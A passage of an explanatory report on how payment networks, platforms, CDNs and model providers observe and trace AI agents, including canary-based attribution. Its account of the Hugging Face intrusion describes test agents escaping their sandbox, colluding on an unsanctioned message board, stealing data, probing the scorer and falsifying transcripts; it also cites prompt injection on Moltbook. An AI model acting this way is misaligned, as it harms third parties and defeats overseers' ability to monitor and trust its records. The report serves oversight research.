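| Fictitious: a wallet pays itself, or the money never leaves a closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal: payer and recipient belong to the same linked group, but some money leaves it | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Unattributed: the recipient is outside any group linked to the payer | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Nearly all of the self-payments came from three wallets, which made about 27 million of them in November 2025 and then stopped within two seconds of each other. In the largest internal group, a funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single recipient, which sent 98% of the money back to the funder. Reproducing every x402 payment in the study would cost about $356,000 in transaction fees, which the facilitators would pay.

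The internal payments are harder to judge than the fictitious ones. A company that manages wallets for thousands of customers might also fund them all from one account, and its transfers could reflect real purchases that the ledger doesn't show. When Ling and colleagues gave the benefit of the doubt to every group linked by only one kind of evidence, fictitious and internal payments still made up 72% of the total, down from 85%.

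The unattributed payments may not be genuine either. Ling and colleagues trained models on human judgements of how suspicious wallets behave, and the models flagged 88% of these payers. This is weaker evidence than a closed loop of money, because the judgements could be biased against ordinary automated buyers.

Of the $12.8 million in unattributed payments, only $187,861 went to services listed in the catalogue. These payments are the clearest evidence of independent sales, though some of the buyers could have undetected links to the sellers. Payments not proven fictitious total $20.3 million. Genuine trade is probably between $187,861 and $20.3 million, or 0.4% to 46% of the total value. Even with every payment on record, Ling and colleagues couldn't narrow the range further without knowing what happened outside the ledger.

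### Cloudflare's wallets and agent names

Cloudflare plans to supply some of the identity information that x402 lacks. *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* (Papper, August 2026) describes an Account Wallet for a person or company and Virtual Wallets for their agents. The account owner would set each agent's allowance, maximum payment and list of approved sellers. An agent could also use a readable name, such as research.example.cloudflare.pay, to show a merchant which organisation it works for. The name would be optional, but a merchant could refuse unnamed agents.

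Very little of this worked at launch. According to Cloudflare's documentation of 19 August 2026, each account could reserve one name, and each reserved name had a public page showing only the name. Reserving a name didn't let anyone hold, send or receive money.

The selling side was further along. Cloudflare's Monetization Gateway lets a website charge agents through x402. By late October 2026, Cloudflare listed several sellers using it, including Stocktwits and Ceramic.ai, and US companies could apply to join a closed beta.

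If the wallets launch as described, Cloudflare will be able to combine records that x402 normally keeps apart. Search Engine Journal notes that the money goes directly from buyer to seller. But Lohe, Ridgely and Papper explain in *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* that Cloudflare checks each payment at the edge of its network, so it would handle both the agent's request and the proof of payment. If the buyer also used a Cloudflare wallet, the company could match both to an account. It would then know whose wallet the agent was using, even if the agent withheld its name from the merchant.

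The merchant could have less information than it does now. Search Engine Journal notes that when agents can try a service without an account, the merchant no longer gets a sign-up record showing which company tried it.

### What a payment record is good for

A payment shows that an agent's decision had consequences. A card network handles the transaction and can refuse it, while a model provider has only the tool's report that the payment went through. The card issuer also has an account holder to contact if something goes wrong.

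This would help detect some problems that affect many agents at once. In the earlier example of shopping agents that all switch insurers on the same day, a card network could see payments moving from one insurer to another, whichever models the agents used. It would have more trouble detecting that two suppliers' agents had raised the price of a hinge from $4 to $5, because a larger bill could also mean that the buyer ordered more hinges. The network would need to see the contents of the cart to tell the difference.

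Payment companies can already analyse records like these quickly. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a large bank whose systems monitored more than 80 million signals a day from payments and other customer activity. The bank added an AI agent that looks for new kinds of fraud and proposes detection rules, which staff must approve. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules.

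The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. In this consultation report, published in June 2026, it warned that agentic AI brings some newer risks and "strongly encouraged" boards to refer to its 12 proposed practices, which include human oversight suited to how autonomous a system is. The practices are not binding, and they concern the AI that financial firms adopt themselves. They would apply to the bank's fraud-detection agent but would not require the bank to monitor the workshop's agent A.

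Payment companies mostly lack a record of what happens without a payment. If an agent asks three suppliers for quotes and buys from one, the card network has no record of the other two negotiations. It also has no record of a deal that collapses over the delivery date, or of a malicious instruction that one agent passes to another in a free message.

PYMNTS's *Bots Run the Internet. Now Someone Has to Run Them* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much agent activity payment networks miss. It reports that HUMAN Security, a company that sells protection against bots, found that 2.3% of agent activity on its platform took place at checkout. The figure comes from the vendor's own customers, and nearly half of their agent traffic was in retail, so it may be a poor guide to agents that exchange messages directly.

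The 2.3% figure is also a share of actions, not the share of shopping trips that end in a purchase. If each checkout counts as one action, 2.3% is about one checkout for every 43 actions. Every agent could be browsing 42 pages and then buying something, or most agents could be looking at a few pages and leaving. A payment network would see nearly all the shopping trips in the first case and very few in the second.

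### One payment at the end of the month

Agents that deal with each other regularly could avoid most payments by keeping a tally. Suppose A buys hardware from B, and B buys cutting plans from A. In one month A makes 1,200 purchases at $5 each and B makes 580 at $10 each, so A owes $6,000 and B owes $5,800. They cancel the debts against each other, and the workshop pays the remaining $200 by card.

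The agents made 1,780 purchases worth $11,800, but the card network records only one payment of $200, less than 2% of the value. From this record, the workshop would appear to be a small customer of the supplier, although it sells the supplier almost as much as it buys. If the two had owed each other equal amounts, there would have been no payment to record.

A tally of debts among three agents can hide the circular pattern that an investigator is looking for. If X owes Y $500, Y owes Z $500 and Z owes X $500, they can cancel the debts without anyone making a payment. The search for circular payments that Tomašev and colleagues propose would then find nothing in the card network's records or on a public ledger.

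Combining payments has ordinary uses too. Cloudflare has proposed a version of x402 that delays settlement and combines charges into a single payment, partly to leave time for disputes and partly to simplify accounting. Its existing system for charging web crawlers similarly logs the pages a crawler visits, then makes one charge. Whoever keeps the log can see each purchase, while the payment network sees only the total.

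An investigator in the hinge case would therefore need to find the tally. A marketplace that kept it could have a complete record of the trade. If A and B each kept their own, the two deployers would have the record in their files, though A's model provider might also have read parts of it. The card network could ask for an itemised bill with the monthly payment, but it could not independently check the items. With pure barter, the network would have no monthly payment to ask about.

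The number of payments can therefore overstate or understate the amount of trade. Millions of payments on x402 may involve almost no trade, while A and B's single payment covers 1,780 purchases.

### The hinge purchase from the card network

In the original purchase, where A pays $240 by card, the network's only record of the exchange shows that the workshop's card account paid the hardware supplier, how much and when. If A is registered with the network's agent scheme and uses it for this payment, the network can also tell that A made the purchase. It doesn't have the twelve messages, the supplier's first offer or the order that A later files on the marketplace. It may not know that the workshop bought hinges unless it receives the contents of the cart.

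The payment network has a broader view of the supplier's other sales. If ten other workshops bought from B that morning and six paid through the same network, it would have records of those six sales, whichever models the agents used and however they found B. But it couldn't tell those sales apart from ones made through B's own website.

The card network would also have a record if the workshop reordered next month, even though A would no longer need to search the registry. If the workshop paid by bank transfer, the two companies' banks would have the record instead of the card network.

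## What large platforms and the networks in front of them can see

A platform on which both agents have accounts, such as a marketplace, a code host or a social network, can record what they write to each other, because they exchange their messages on its servers. A card network has no record of what they write before one of them pays. The platform can't follow the agents once they leave. A website that agents only visit has less information about them. It receives their requests, as does the content delivery network that carries them, but often can't tell whom an agent works for.

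### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote through an API, and people are only supposed to read. The operator stores each message with the account that sent it, so it can see which accounts are interacting on the site and the full content of their messages.

Outsiders can collect much of this too. *Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gathered 44,411 posts and 12,209 topic communities from the site's first days. It found that a few agents could flood the site by posting at intervals of less than a minute.

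*Hacking Moltbook* (2026) describes a misconfigured database that anyone could read, which briefly gave researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, something close to the operator's view of Moltbook. The platform advertised 1.5 million agents, but the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents per owner. One person could register agents in bulk, and a person could post as an agent with a simple script.

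Treating each account as an independent agent would therefore greatly overstate the number of deployers, and could make one owner's thousand accounts look like independent agreement. The operator can correct for this because it knows which owner registered each account, but someone who copies the public posts can't.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used timing to look for human involvement. OpenClaw agents wake on a regular schedule, so an agent left alone posts at fairly even intervals, and a person who prompts it makes those intervals less even. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. An account that posts every four hours scores 0. One with gaps of 1, 7, 1 and 7 hours has the same average gap but scores 0.75.

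Li traced six episodes that spread widely, and none began with an account that was clearly acting on its own. Four accounts wrote about a third of all the comments. Posting at regular intervals is only indirect evidence that an account is an agent, since a person's script can also post on schedule. The operator of a site meant for agents therefore has to guess which accounts are agents, even with every message in its database.

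The operator also can't see what an agent does after reading a post. Riegler and Gautam counted 506 attempts to plant instructions in posts. The operator could find all of those posts and perhaps every agent that fetched them. But if an agent obeyed one by emailing its owner's passwords to a stranger, the email would leave from the owner's machine, and the operator wouldn't see it.

### GitHub

On GitHub, where programmers store and review code, many coding agents leave identifiable traces, such as an account name or a standard prefix on the names of their branches (working copies of the code). *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) used such traces to find more than 456,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from five coding agents, which worked for some 47,000 developers across about 61,000 projects. The agents worked faster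 than people, but projects accepted their proposals less often.

OpenAI's Codex accounted for more than 400,000 of these pull requests. That count may reflect labelling as much as use, because a developer who runs another agent on a laptop can submit its work under their own name. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) looked for a wider range of traces, including the instruction files developers write for their agents, and estimated that 16% to 23% of 129,134 projects had adopted coding agents. Both studies rely largely on data from 2025, so the current numbers are probably higher.

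GitHub itself can rely less on labels, because it can see which account and which connected software made each request. If one company's agent proposes a change and another company's agent reviews it, GitHub has the proposal, the comments and the decision. It doesn't have the work that came before the proposal. For example, an agent might spend an hour running tests on a developer's machine, and GitHub would receive only the finished code.

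### Markets designed for observation

Tomašev and colleagues propose "sandbox" economies for agents, designed so that the operator can audit every transaction. These economies could be sealed off from the outside world or connected to it through controlled openings. The search for circular payments and the circuit breakers described earlier would both depend on the transaction records.

Such a market could be better placed than a model provider to investigate price collusion. Suppose the two suppliers whose hinges rose from $4 to $5 both sold there. The operator would have every seller's prices, whichever models the agents used, but it wouldn't have the agents' reasoning unless its rules required them to submit it. The operator could also hide one supplier's price from the other's agent for a week and see whether the agent still matched it. The test wouldn't work if the agent could find the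 price elsewhere.

The same weakness affects the whole design. The operator of a completely sealed market sees everything, but nobody can buy real hinges there. Once the market is connected to banks, websites and email, agents can agree terms through those channels and use the market only to record the result. Reid and colleagues describe this as substrate escape, and the operator couldn't tell from its own records how often it happened. Deployers would also need a good reason to join a market whose operator can read everything their agents write.

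### What a visited site can see

An ordinary website has far less control over the agents that use it. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (5 November 2026) argues that servers now deal with intermediaries that hide the user. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* (2026) retells the post's example of Ezra, a personal assistant who runs errands for four clients. If a client disputes a purchase, the shop can't prove which of the four authorised it. If a bank notices that one client is using Ezra to guess passwords, it can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three.

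Websites used to recognise a customer by a combination of device, internet address and browser. When many customers share a hosted agent, their requests come from the same place and look identical. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Cloudflare's post mainly concerns agents that run on remote computers, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots. An agent that runs in the customer's own browser may keep their usual device and address, but the site may then not notice the agent.

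Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (4 November 2026) announced tools that give site owners more information about personal agents. According to Biometric Update, customers can now see how many requests each visiting agent makes, the pages it requests and the errors it encounters. Some can also compare how much an operator's agents take from a site with how many visitors the operator sends back. But the site has no record of what an agent does with a page after it leaves the server.

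### How much traffic comes from agents

Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (30 September 2026) reports that more than half the traffic reaching sites on its network is automated and that AI agents are the fastest-growing part of that traffic. Agents' share could still be small, because automated traffic also includes search engine crawlers, security scanners and programs that collect text for training models.

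Search Engine Journal cites Cloudflare's public statistics showing that bots made 60.6% of requests for web pages in the seven days to 10 August 2026. The article calls this share "an outer bound rather than a count of agent traffic". Rijo notes that Cloudflare's post of 5 November gives no figure for agent traffic.

Some reports have blurred the difference between AI agents and bots in general. *Maszyny zdominowały internet*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, reports that agent traffic rose by more than 1,700% and that bots produce nearly 60% of online activity, then quotes a Cloudflare executive who attributes internet traffic to AI agents. A 1,700% rise makes agent traffic 18 times what it was, but it doesn't establish what share of all traffic comes from agents. If total traffic stayed the same, that share could have gone from 0.1% to 1.8%, or from 2% to 36%.

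Cloudflare's *Ein Jahr nach dem ersten Content Independence Day*, the German edition of its July 2026 report, also treats all automated traffic as agent traffic. It announces that "agent traffic" has crossed a historic threshold, but its evidence is that more than half of traffic no longer comes from humans. Much of that traffic may not come from agents, because a crawler that gathers training data isn't acting for a customer who is waiting for an answer, and the same report finds that 52% of requests from the crawlers it classifies were for AI training in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025.

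Even the upper bound covers only traffic that Cloudflare recognises as automated. Cloudflare's *봇과 인간의 비교를 넘어서기*, a post about moving beyond the distinction between bots and humans, says that requests from AI assistants can overlap with ordinary browser traffic. If Cloudflare counts some agents as people, the true share of agents could in principle be higher than its figure for bots. All these figures count requests rather than agents, so agents that make more requests count for more.

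### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth is a way for an agent to sign its web requests so that a site can check who runs it. It relies on a pair of cryptographic keys, a private one that makes signatures and a public one that anyone can use to check them. Cloudflare describes the main parts in its proposal:

1. The company that runs the agent keeps the private key and publishes the public key in a directory on its own website.
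2. For each request, the agent's software adds a header that gives the directory's address.
3. It signs that header together with the domain name of the site it is visiting. It also attaches the time, an expiry time, an identifier for the key and a tag that marks the signature as belonging to a bot.
4. The site, or the network in front of it, fetches the public key and checks the signature.

Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* shows a real request from OpenAI's agent. The signature covered the domain, the page, the type of request and the header naming chatgpt.com as the signer, and it expired after an hour. A site that checked it would know that someone with OpenAI's key had made that type of request for that page within the past hour.

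The site wouldn't know which of OpenAI's customers had sent the agent, since the signature identifies only the company. The signed fields in Castle's example also leave out the request body, where an agent would normally put the details of an order. The signature would therefore be poor evidence in a dispute over whether the agent had ordered 10 hinges or 100.

The signer may not be the company that built the agent. Browserbase, which rents out browsers for agents to use, says Web Bot Auth lets it vouch for its customers' agents. A site could then trace a request to Browserbase but would have to ask Browserbase for anything more. Lee writes in *The age of agents* that a bot's owner used to control what it did, whereas an agent also takes directions from the individual people who use it.

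### How the Hashed User ID works

Cloudflare's Hashed User ID helps deal with a single customer of a shared agent, a problem that Web Bot Auth leaves open. Lee, in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection*, defines it as an identifier for a single domain that Cloudflare generates by hashing a username. Hashing turns text into a code that is hard to reverse and is always the same for the same text.

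Suppose a marketplace uses this service and Ezra is a hosted agent with four customers. One customer has Ezra log in to the marketplace with their username. The request passes through Cloudflare's network, which calculates the code, as Cloudflare's *Follow the thread* (2026) explains. The next time that customer logs in, through Ezra or directly, the code is the same. If the account starts making fraudulent orders, the marketplace can block that code without blocking Ezra's other three customers.

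Cloudflare makes a Hashed User ID from an account that the marketplace already has, and no agent or operator signs it. The marketplace therefore learns nothing new about who the customer is, but it can recognise and block one account before the requests reach its servers. The ID hides the username from staff who look at the dashboard, though Cloudflare's systems handled the login that contained it.

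The method can't distinguish customers who never log in, and someone who opens five accounts gets five codes. Each code applies to only one domain, so two sites can't compare codes to tell whether they share a customer. The feature was still in early access when Cloudflare described it in November.

Biometric Update reports that Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, the company behind the World ID identity scheme, have proposed Trusted Agent Delegation, which has four levels of identification. A site would choose a level based on the risk of what the agent is trying to do.

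| Level | What identifies the user | What the site can judge or block |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No identifier | Only the agent as a whole |
| Session | A link between a session's requests and one running copy of the agent | One session |
| Account | A stable identifier from the agent's operator or a third party | One user, across sessions |
| Unique | A third party's identifier that is the same everywhere, such as a government ID or World ID | One person, wherever a site asks for it |

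Web Bot Auth alone leaves a site at the "nothing" level, because a signature identifies the agent's operator, not its user. A Hashed User ID comes close to the "account" level for customers who log in. At the "unique" level, a site could tell that five accounts belonged to the same person, but this would work only for people with a suitable identifier. Tools for Humanity says that World ID has more than 40 million users and that it has verified nearly 20 million of them in person.

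### Objections to Cloudflare's role

Cloudflare stands in front of a large share of the web, including about 42% of the remote endpoints in the public MCP registry, so its rules for agents affect many sites at once. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports signed requests but objects to the programme Cloudflare has built on them. To become a "Verified Bot" or "Signed Agent", an operator has to apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic, and Cloudflare removes operators that become inactive. If the furniture workshop ran its own agent and contacted 20 suppliers a month, it would probably never qualify and would need a larger company to sign its requests.

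Cloudflare may also have a conflict of interest. Search Engine Journal's *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* points out that Cloudflare both hosts and blocks agents, and plans to sell them wallets. Cloudflare also sets the defaults that many site owners never change. According to its post on new controls for AI traffic, *내 사이트, 내 규칙*, sites that join from 15 September 2026 block agents on pages with advertisements unless the owner chooses otherwise. Search crawlers can still visit those pages.

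Other objections concern Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), a proposal that Cloudflare announced in June 2026 with the makers of Chrome, Edge and Firefox. A site that had good reason to believe a visitor was a person, or an agent working for one, would give the visitor's browser an anonymous token to show to other sites. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (2026) raises concerns about who may issue tokens, since a few infrastructure companies could end up deciding who counts as human online. SoylentNews (2026), reposting an article from The Register, warns that the tokens could become a barrier to access and wouldn't stop sites from tracking browsers in other ways.

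Cloudflare replies that the alternatives are worse for agents and their users. Bryan Becker, who wrote the post of 5 November, said at a joint session with Tools for Humanity that "we need to make sure these agents have more access". Otherwise, he argued, people would switch to agents that ignore the rules. Cloudflare advises most sites to allow verified agents, and it has said that agents may choose whether to declare an identity. It also says that sites couldn't use PACT to track people. The company plans to develop the standards through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF).

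Becker's argument is plausible, though it serves Cloudflare's interests. If sites turned away every agent that identified itself, fewer agents would do so honestly, and sites would know even less about their visitors. Becker's reply is weaker on centralisation. With an open standard, any site can check a signature without Cloudflare's help, but someone still has to decide which signers to trust, and most sites will probably accept whatever list comes with their security service. Cloudflare has founded a coalition to work on this, but Rijo notes that it hasn't named the members.

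The privacy objection is also hard to satisfy without giving up some ability to observe. With PACT as proposed, a site could admit an agent knowing that a person was behind it, but not who. If the agent caused harm, nobody could use the token to find its deployer. A persistent identifier would make that possible, but sites could also use it to track a person across the web.

### The hinge purchase from both positions

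In the hinge purchase, the marketplace is a platform for the workshop but not for the negotiation, because A and B exchanged their messages elsewhere. The content delivery network in front of B carried those messages. Networks that filter requests normally decrypt them first, so this network could read all twelve messages unless A and B had added their own encryption.

| | Marketplace | Network in front of B |
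|---|---|---|
| The twelve messages | No record | All of them, in both directions |
| The payment | Whatever A wrote in the order | A record only if A paid through a page on B's server |
| The order that A filed | Full text | No record |
| Who A works for | The workshop's account | The address of A's rented machine, the signer if A signs its requests, and anything A says about itself |
| Who B works for | The supplier's name in the order, or its account if it has one | The supplier, which is its customer |
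| B's other ten buyers that morning | Only those that also filed orders there | All ten, if they contacted B's server |

The marketplace has the better evidence of who placed the order, but it may not know that an agent placed it. If A logged in with the workshop's password through an ordinary browser, the order could look as if an employee had typed it. The marketplace's only evidence of the price is what A reported.

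The network in front of B's server is better placed than A's model provider to study B's behaviour, because it could compare the prices B offered to all eleven workshops. It couldn't see how B chose those prices, because B is self-hosted. If A and B had negotiated through the marketplace's messaging system instead, the marketplace would have had the twelve messages, and the network in front of B's server would have had no record of A.

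## Linking the records of different observers

After the hinge purchase, the model provider, the card network, the marketplace and the network in front of B each hold part of the record. Before two observers can combine their parts, they have to recognise that they recorded the same agent. The two deployers could tell them this after an ordinary purchase, but when an agent has done harm, the victim often doesn't know which company to ask.

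### The attribution gap

Chocron and colleagues describe the problem as a gap between the victim's records and the model provider's. The victim can see the agent's actions, the network addresses they came from and any accounts the agent used, but not which company's model it runs on. The model provider knows which account made each model call, but it can't see what the agent did with the answers. If someone outside complains, the provider can't quickly find the session among all those running at the time.

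For example, a shop's price-monitoring agent might have a faulty setting and send millions of queries an hour to another company's server. That company can block the traffic but can't warn the shop, which may not know that anything is wrong. The shop's model provider could warn it, but has received no complaint that it can match to an account.

Chocron and colleagues argue that agents aren't inherently more anonymous than people, because they use the same networks and accounts and leave similar traces. Investigators can already trace an agent by combining platform records, payment trails and court orders, but the researchers worry that this takes too long to repeat for every incident. They compare the problem to that of handling software vulnerability reports, which rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. The US agency that catalogues these vulnerabilities processed a record of nearly 42,000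 in 2025, but its backlog still grew.

Agent incidents may not multiply in the same way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 cases in which major developers' agents defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Investigators could handle 44 cases one at a time. But such a list includes a case only after somebody has worked out whose agent it was, so it can't show how many incidents remain untraced.

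### Who saw what in the Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is a good case for examining the gap because OpenAI and Hugging Face both later published what they had known. The attackers were agents that OpenAI was running through ExploitGym, a test of cybersecurity skills. They escaped their isolated environment and, according to OpenAI's technical report, first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. The intrusion continued until 13 July.

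Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, shows that a victim can have an extensive record of an incident without knowing who is responsible. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events and had concluded that an autonomous agent system caused them. It didn't know which model the agents used, or whether it was a hosted model or an open-weight one running without restrictions.

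Hugging Face later reconstructed the attack in more detail. It counted about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July in logs on a code sandbox that the agent had used (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*).

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Neither company knew that the intruder was OpenAI's own software.

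Two days later, OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity in its research systems. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs within six hours, but they still saw no sign of a connection to Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company, and they told Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these during its own investigation. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

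Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this exchange his favourite detail, because OpenAI discovered that it was responsible by asking for a precaution the victim had already taken. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July.

The table counts the days from each record to the match on 20 July.

| Date | Record | Who had it | Days until the match |
|---|---|---|---|
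| About 26 May | Agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet against the rules | A team at OpenAI | 55 |
| 27 June | Unusual traffic inside the research network, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run | OpenAI's incident responders | 23 |
| 5 July | A break-in to an internal store of software packages, with administrator rights | OpenAI's incident responders | 15 |
| 11 July | First confidential data taken from Hugging Face | Both companies, in separate logs | 9 |
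| 16 July | Hugging Face's disclosure | The public | 4 |
| 19 July | Unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI's security monitoring | 1 |

The first three rows describe warning signs from before the attack, so their delays don't measure how long attribution took. The attack itself went unattributed for nine days.

### Access or attention

Hugging Face had examined the attack closely, but it couldn't search any model provider's logs and didn't know which provider to approach. It is unclear when Hugging Face found the name of OpenAI's server, or whether the name alone would have pointed to OpenAI.

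OpenAI had the access but didn't link what its different teams knew. Around 26 May an internal team noticed agents using the package store as a message board. On 27 June responders connected similar activity to ExploitGym and advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July they found the break-in, took the store offline and rebuilt it, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. The people in charge of incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

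Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The company concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also claims that its current monitoring, which examines agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is the company's own judgement in hindsight, but it implies that the necessary information was already on OpenAI's machines.

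Closer attention at OpenAI could have prevented the attack, while better access for Hugging Face would only have shortened the search for the culprit afterwards. The nine days could easily have been longer. Agents attacking OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert on 19 July, and OpenAI describes that incident as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face breach. Without it, it might have taken much longer for anyone to look for the credentials that connected the two investigations.

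The May activity shows how little a victim might notice. Agents in an unrelated research run found login tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed online and used them to create a repository on the site. Hugging Face's logs would presumably have recorded the tokens' owners as its creators. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the activity was connected to the July attack.

### What the combined records showed

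Attributing the attack to OpenAI didn't explain what the agents had been doing. In an update on 29 July, OpenAI (2026) said it was working with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check what the models had done on its own network and Hugging Face's. It also let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend six days at its offices.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. The researchers had most of the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. Few outside observers of a population of agents have had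 this much access, but all of these agents belonged to one deployer.

Hugging Face had inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning in the transcripts, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, a motive that could also explain the logged actions.

Even with these records, the researchers had trouble linking them:

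- **Missing data.** The datasets left out a small fraction of the agents' activity. OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts only for the third visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps.
- **Identity.** Agents chose their own names on the board. The researchers first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project and learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name.
- **Time.** They had to reconstruct the timestamps in their charts, which may contain small errors.
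- **Falsification.** Agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though only on a small scale.
- **Volume.** There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. They estimate that the investigation used about $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI supplied for free.

The falsified transcripts are a reason to link records even when investigators know who the deployer is. If an agent can alter the log of its own work, investigators need a second log that it can't alter. Hugging Face's record of the commands that arrived at its servers could be that second log for part of the attack.

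A victim may hold the right records and still have difficulty using them. Hugging Face needed AI to analyse its log. At first it tried hosted models, which blocked its requests because the log was full of real attack commands, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own machines.

According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and analyse their training data. Tracing an agent to an account requires far less access.

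### How the canary protocol works

Chocron and colleagues propose a faster way to trace an agent, using canaries, which are distinctive pieces of content placed where the agent will read them. The agent passes what it reads to its model, so the canary appears in the model provider's log next to an account. An authority that providers recognise, which could be a police force, a platform's abuse team or an infrastructure company, makes the request on the victim's behalf.

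Suppose that agent A's software gets stuck and asks B for a new quote every second. The supplier can trace the requests to a cloud host but not to the workshop. The protocol would then take four steps:

1. **Inject.** The authority has B include an invented reference code, such as HNG-48K2Z7, in its next quote.
2. **Request.** B sends the quote at 10:02:15. The authority asks each participating provider to search for the code between 10:01:45 and 10:02:45, which allows for queues and clocks that disagree slightly.
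3. **Search.** Each provider checks the sessions that were active in that minute. A's provider finds the code in one of them.
4. **Return.** The provider now has the workshop's account. It can warn the workshop, slow its calls or suspend it. It can also report the match to the authority, which may need a court order to get the account holder's details.

The authority never sees other customers' sessions, and the workshop doesn't have to register A in advance.

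This example is easy because B can send A a message at any time. If an agent can't be contacted, the authority has to guess where it will go next, leave canaries there and record when the agent reads one. An agent that works through a company's staff list, for instance, will probably reach the next name on it. If the guess is wrong, the agent never reads the canary, so the authority is more likely to miss an agent than to make a false accusation.

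A reference code is a lexical canary, which the provider finds by searching for the exact text. Ordinary processing can alter or remove the code. A voice agent may mishear it, and a browsing agent may leave it out when summarising the page.

A semantic canary survives rewording because it consists of features such as a caller's mood or a page's purpose and layout. A single feature is not enough to identify anyone, since many callers are angry, for example. The authority therefore picks several features at random from a long list and keeps its choice secret from the agent's deployer. The provider uses a classifier to look for sessions that contain enough of the chosen features.

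### How well the search works

Chocron and colleagues tested both kinds of canary on synthetic conversations, web pages from a public archive, and a cybersecurity agent's attempts at 15 challenges that the researchers had built.

When nothing altered the text before it reached the model, the search found every reference code in the conversations and every random identifier in the cybersecurity tasks. When a language model first extracted a web page's content, the visible codes in the published results survived more than 60% of the time.

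For the semantic canaries, the researchers planted five features and counted a match if the classifier found at least three or four of them:

| Setting | Features required | Marked items found | Unmarked items wrongly matched | Unmarked items tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 180,000 |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | About 200,000 |
| Cybersecurity tasks | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 150 |

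A provider can reduce false matches by using a stricter test. Requiring all five features on web pages cut the false match rate from 10.6% to 2.0%, but the search then found only 86.3% of the marked pages. The detection rates for web pages and cybersecurity tasks may be too high, because the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones and gave the classifier more text to analyze. Deployers who know about the method can lower detection rates by rewriting or discarding what their agents read, though this often makes the agents worse at their tasks.

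As with the classifiers for cloud hosts, even a low error rate can leave the correct match among many false ones. If 100,000 conversations were active during the search window, an error rate of 1.5% would produce 1,500 false matches. Chocron and colleagues therefore describe the result as a ranked list of candidates for staff to review.

Repeating the search would shorten the list. If the authority planted new features in two later messages to the same agent, and false matches were independent, the 1,500 false matches would fall to about 22 after the second search and less than one after the third. The right session would match in all three searches about 90% of the time. But the false matches probably wouldn't be independent, because a long, varied conversation is more likely to match in each search.

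The time a search takes depends on how many sessions were active in the window, not on the size of the whole log. Chocron and colleagues timed the search for exact codes on 2,000 to 13,000 sessions and found that the time grew in proportion to the number of sessions. At that rate, searching a million sessions would take about 77 times as long as searching 13,000, though a provider could divide the work among many machines. A semantic search also has to run a classifier on every active session. The researchers expect this to be practical because providers already run similar classifiers for safety, but their timings for exact codes don't show that it is.

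### What the protocol depends on

The provider must still have the log when the request arrives. Under zero data retention, there may be nothing left to search unless the provider runs the search almost immediately or keeps a temporary copy for this purpose.

The agent's model provider also has to take part. The victim doesn't know which model the agent uses, so the authority has to ask every provider, and a search may find nothing only because the agent's provider didn't take part. If the agent reaches its model through a reseller or router, the first match may lead to that company's account, and somebody then has to search the company's logs too.

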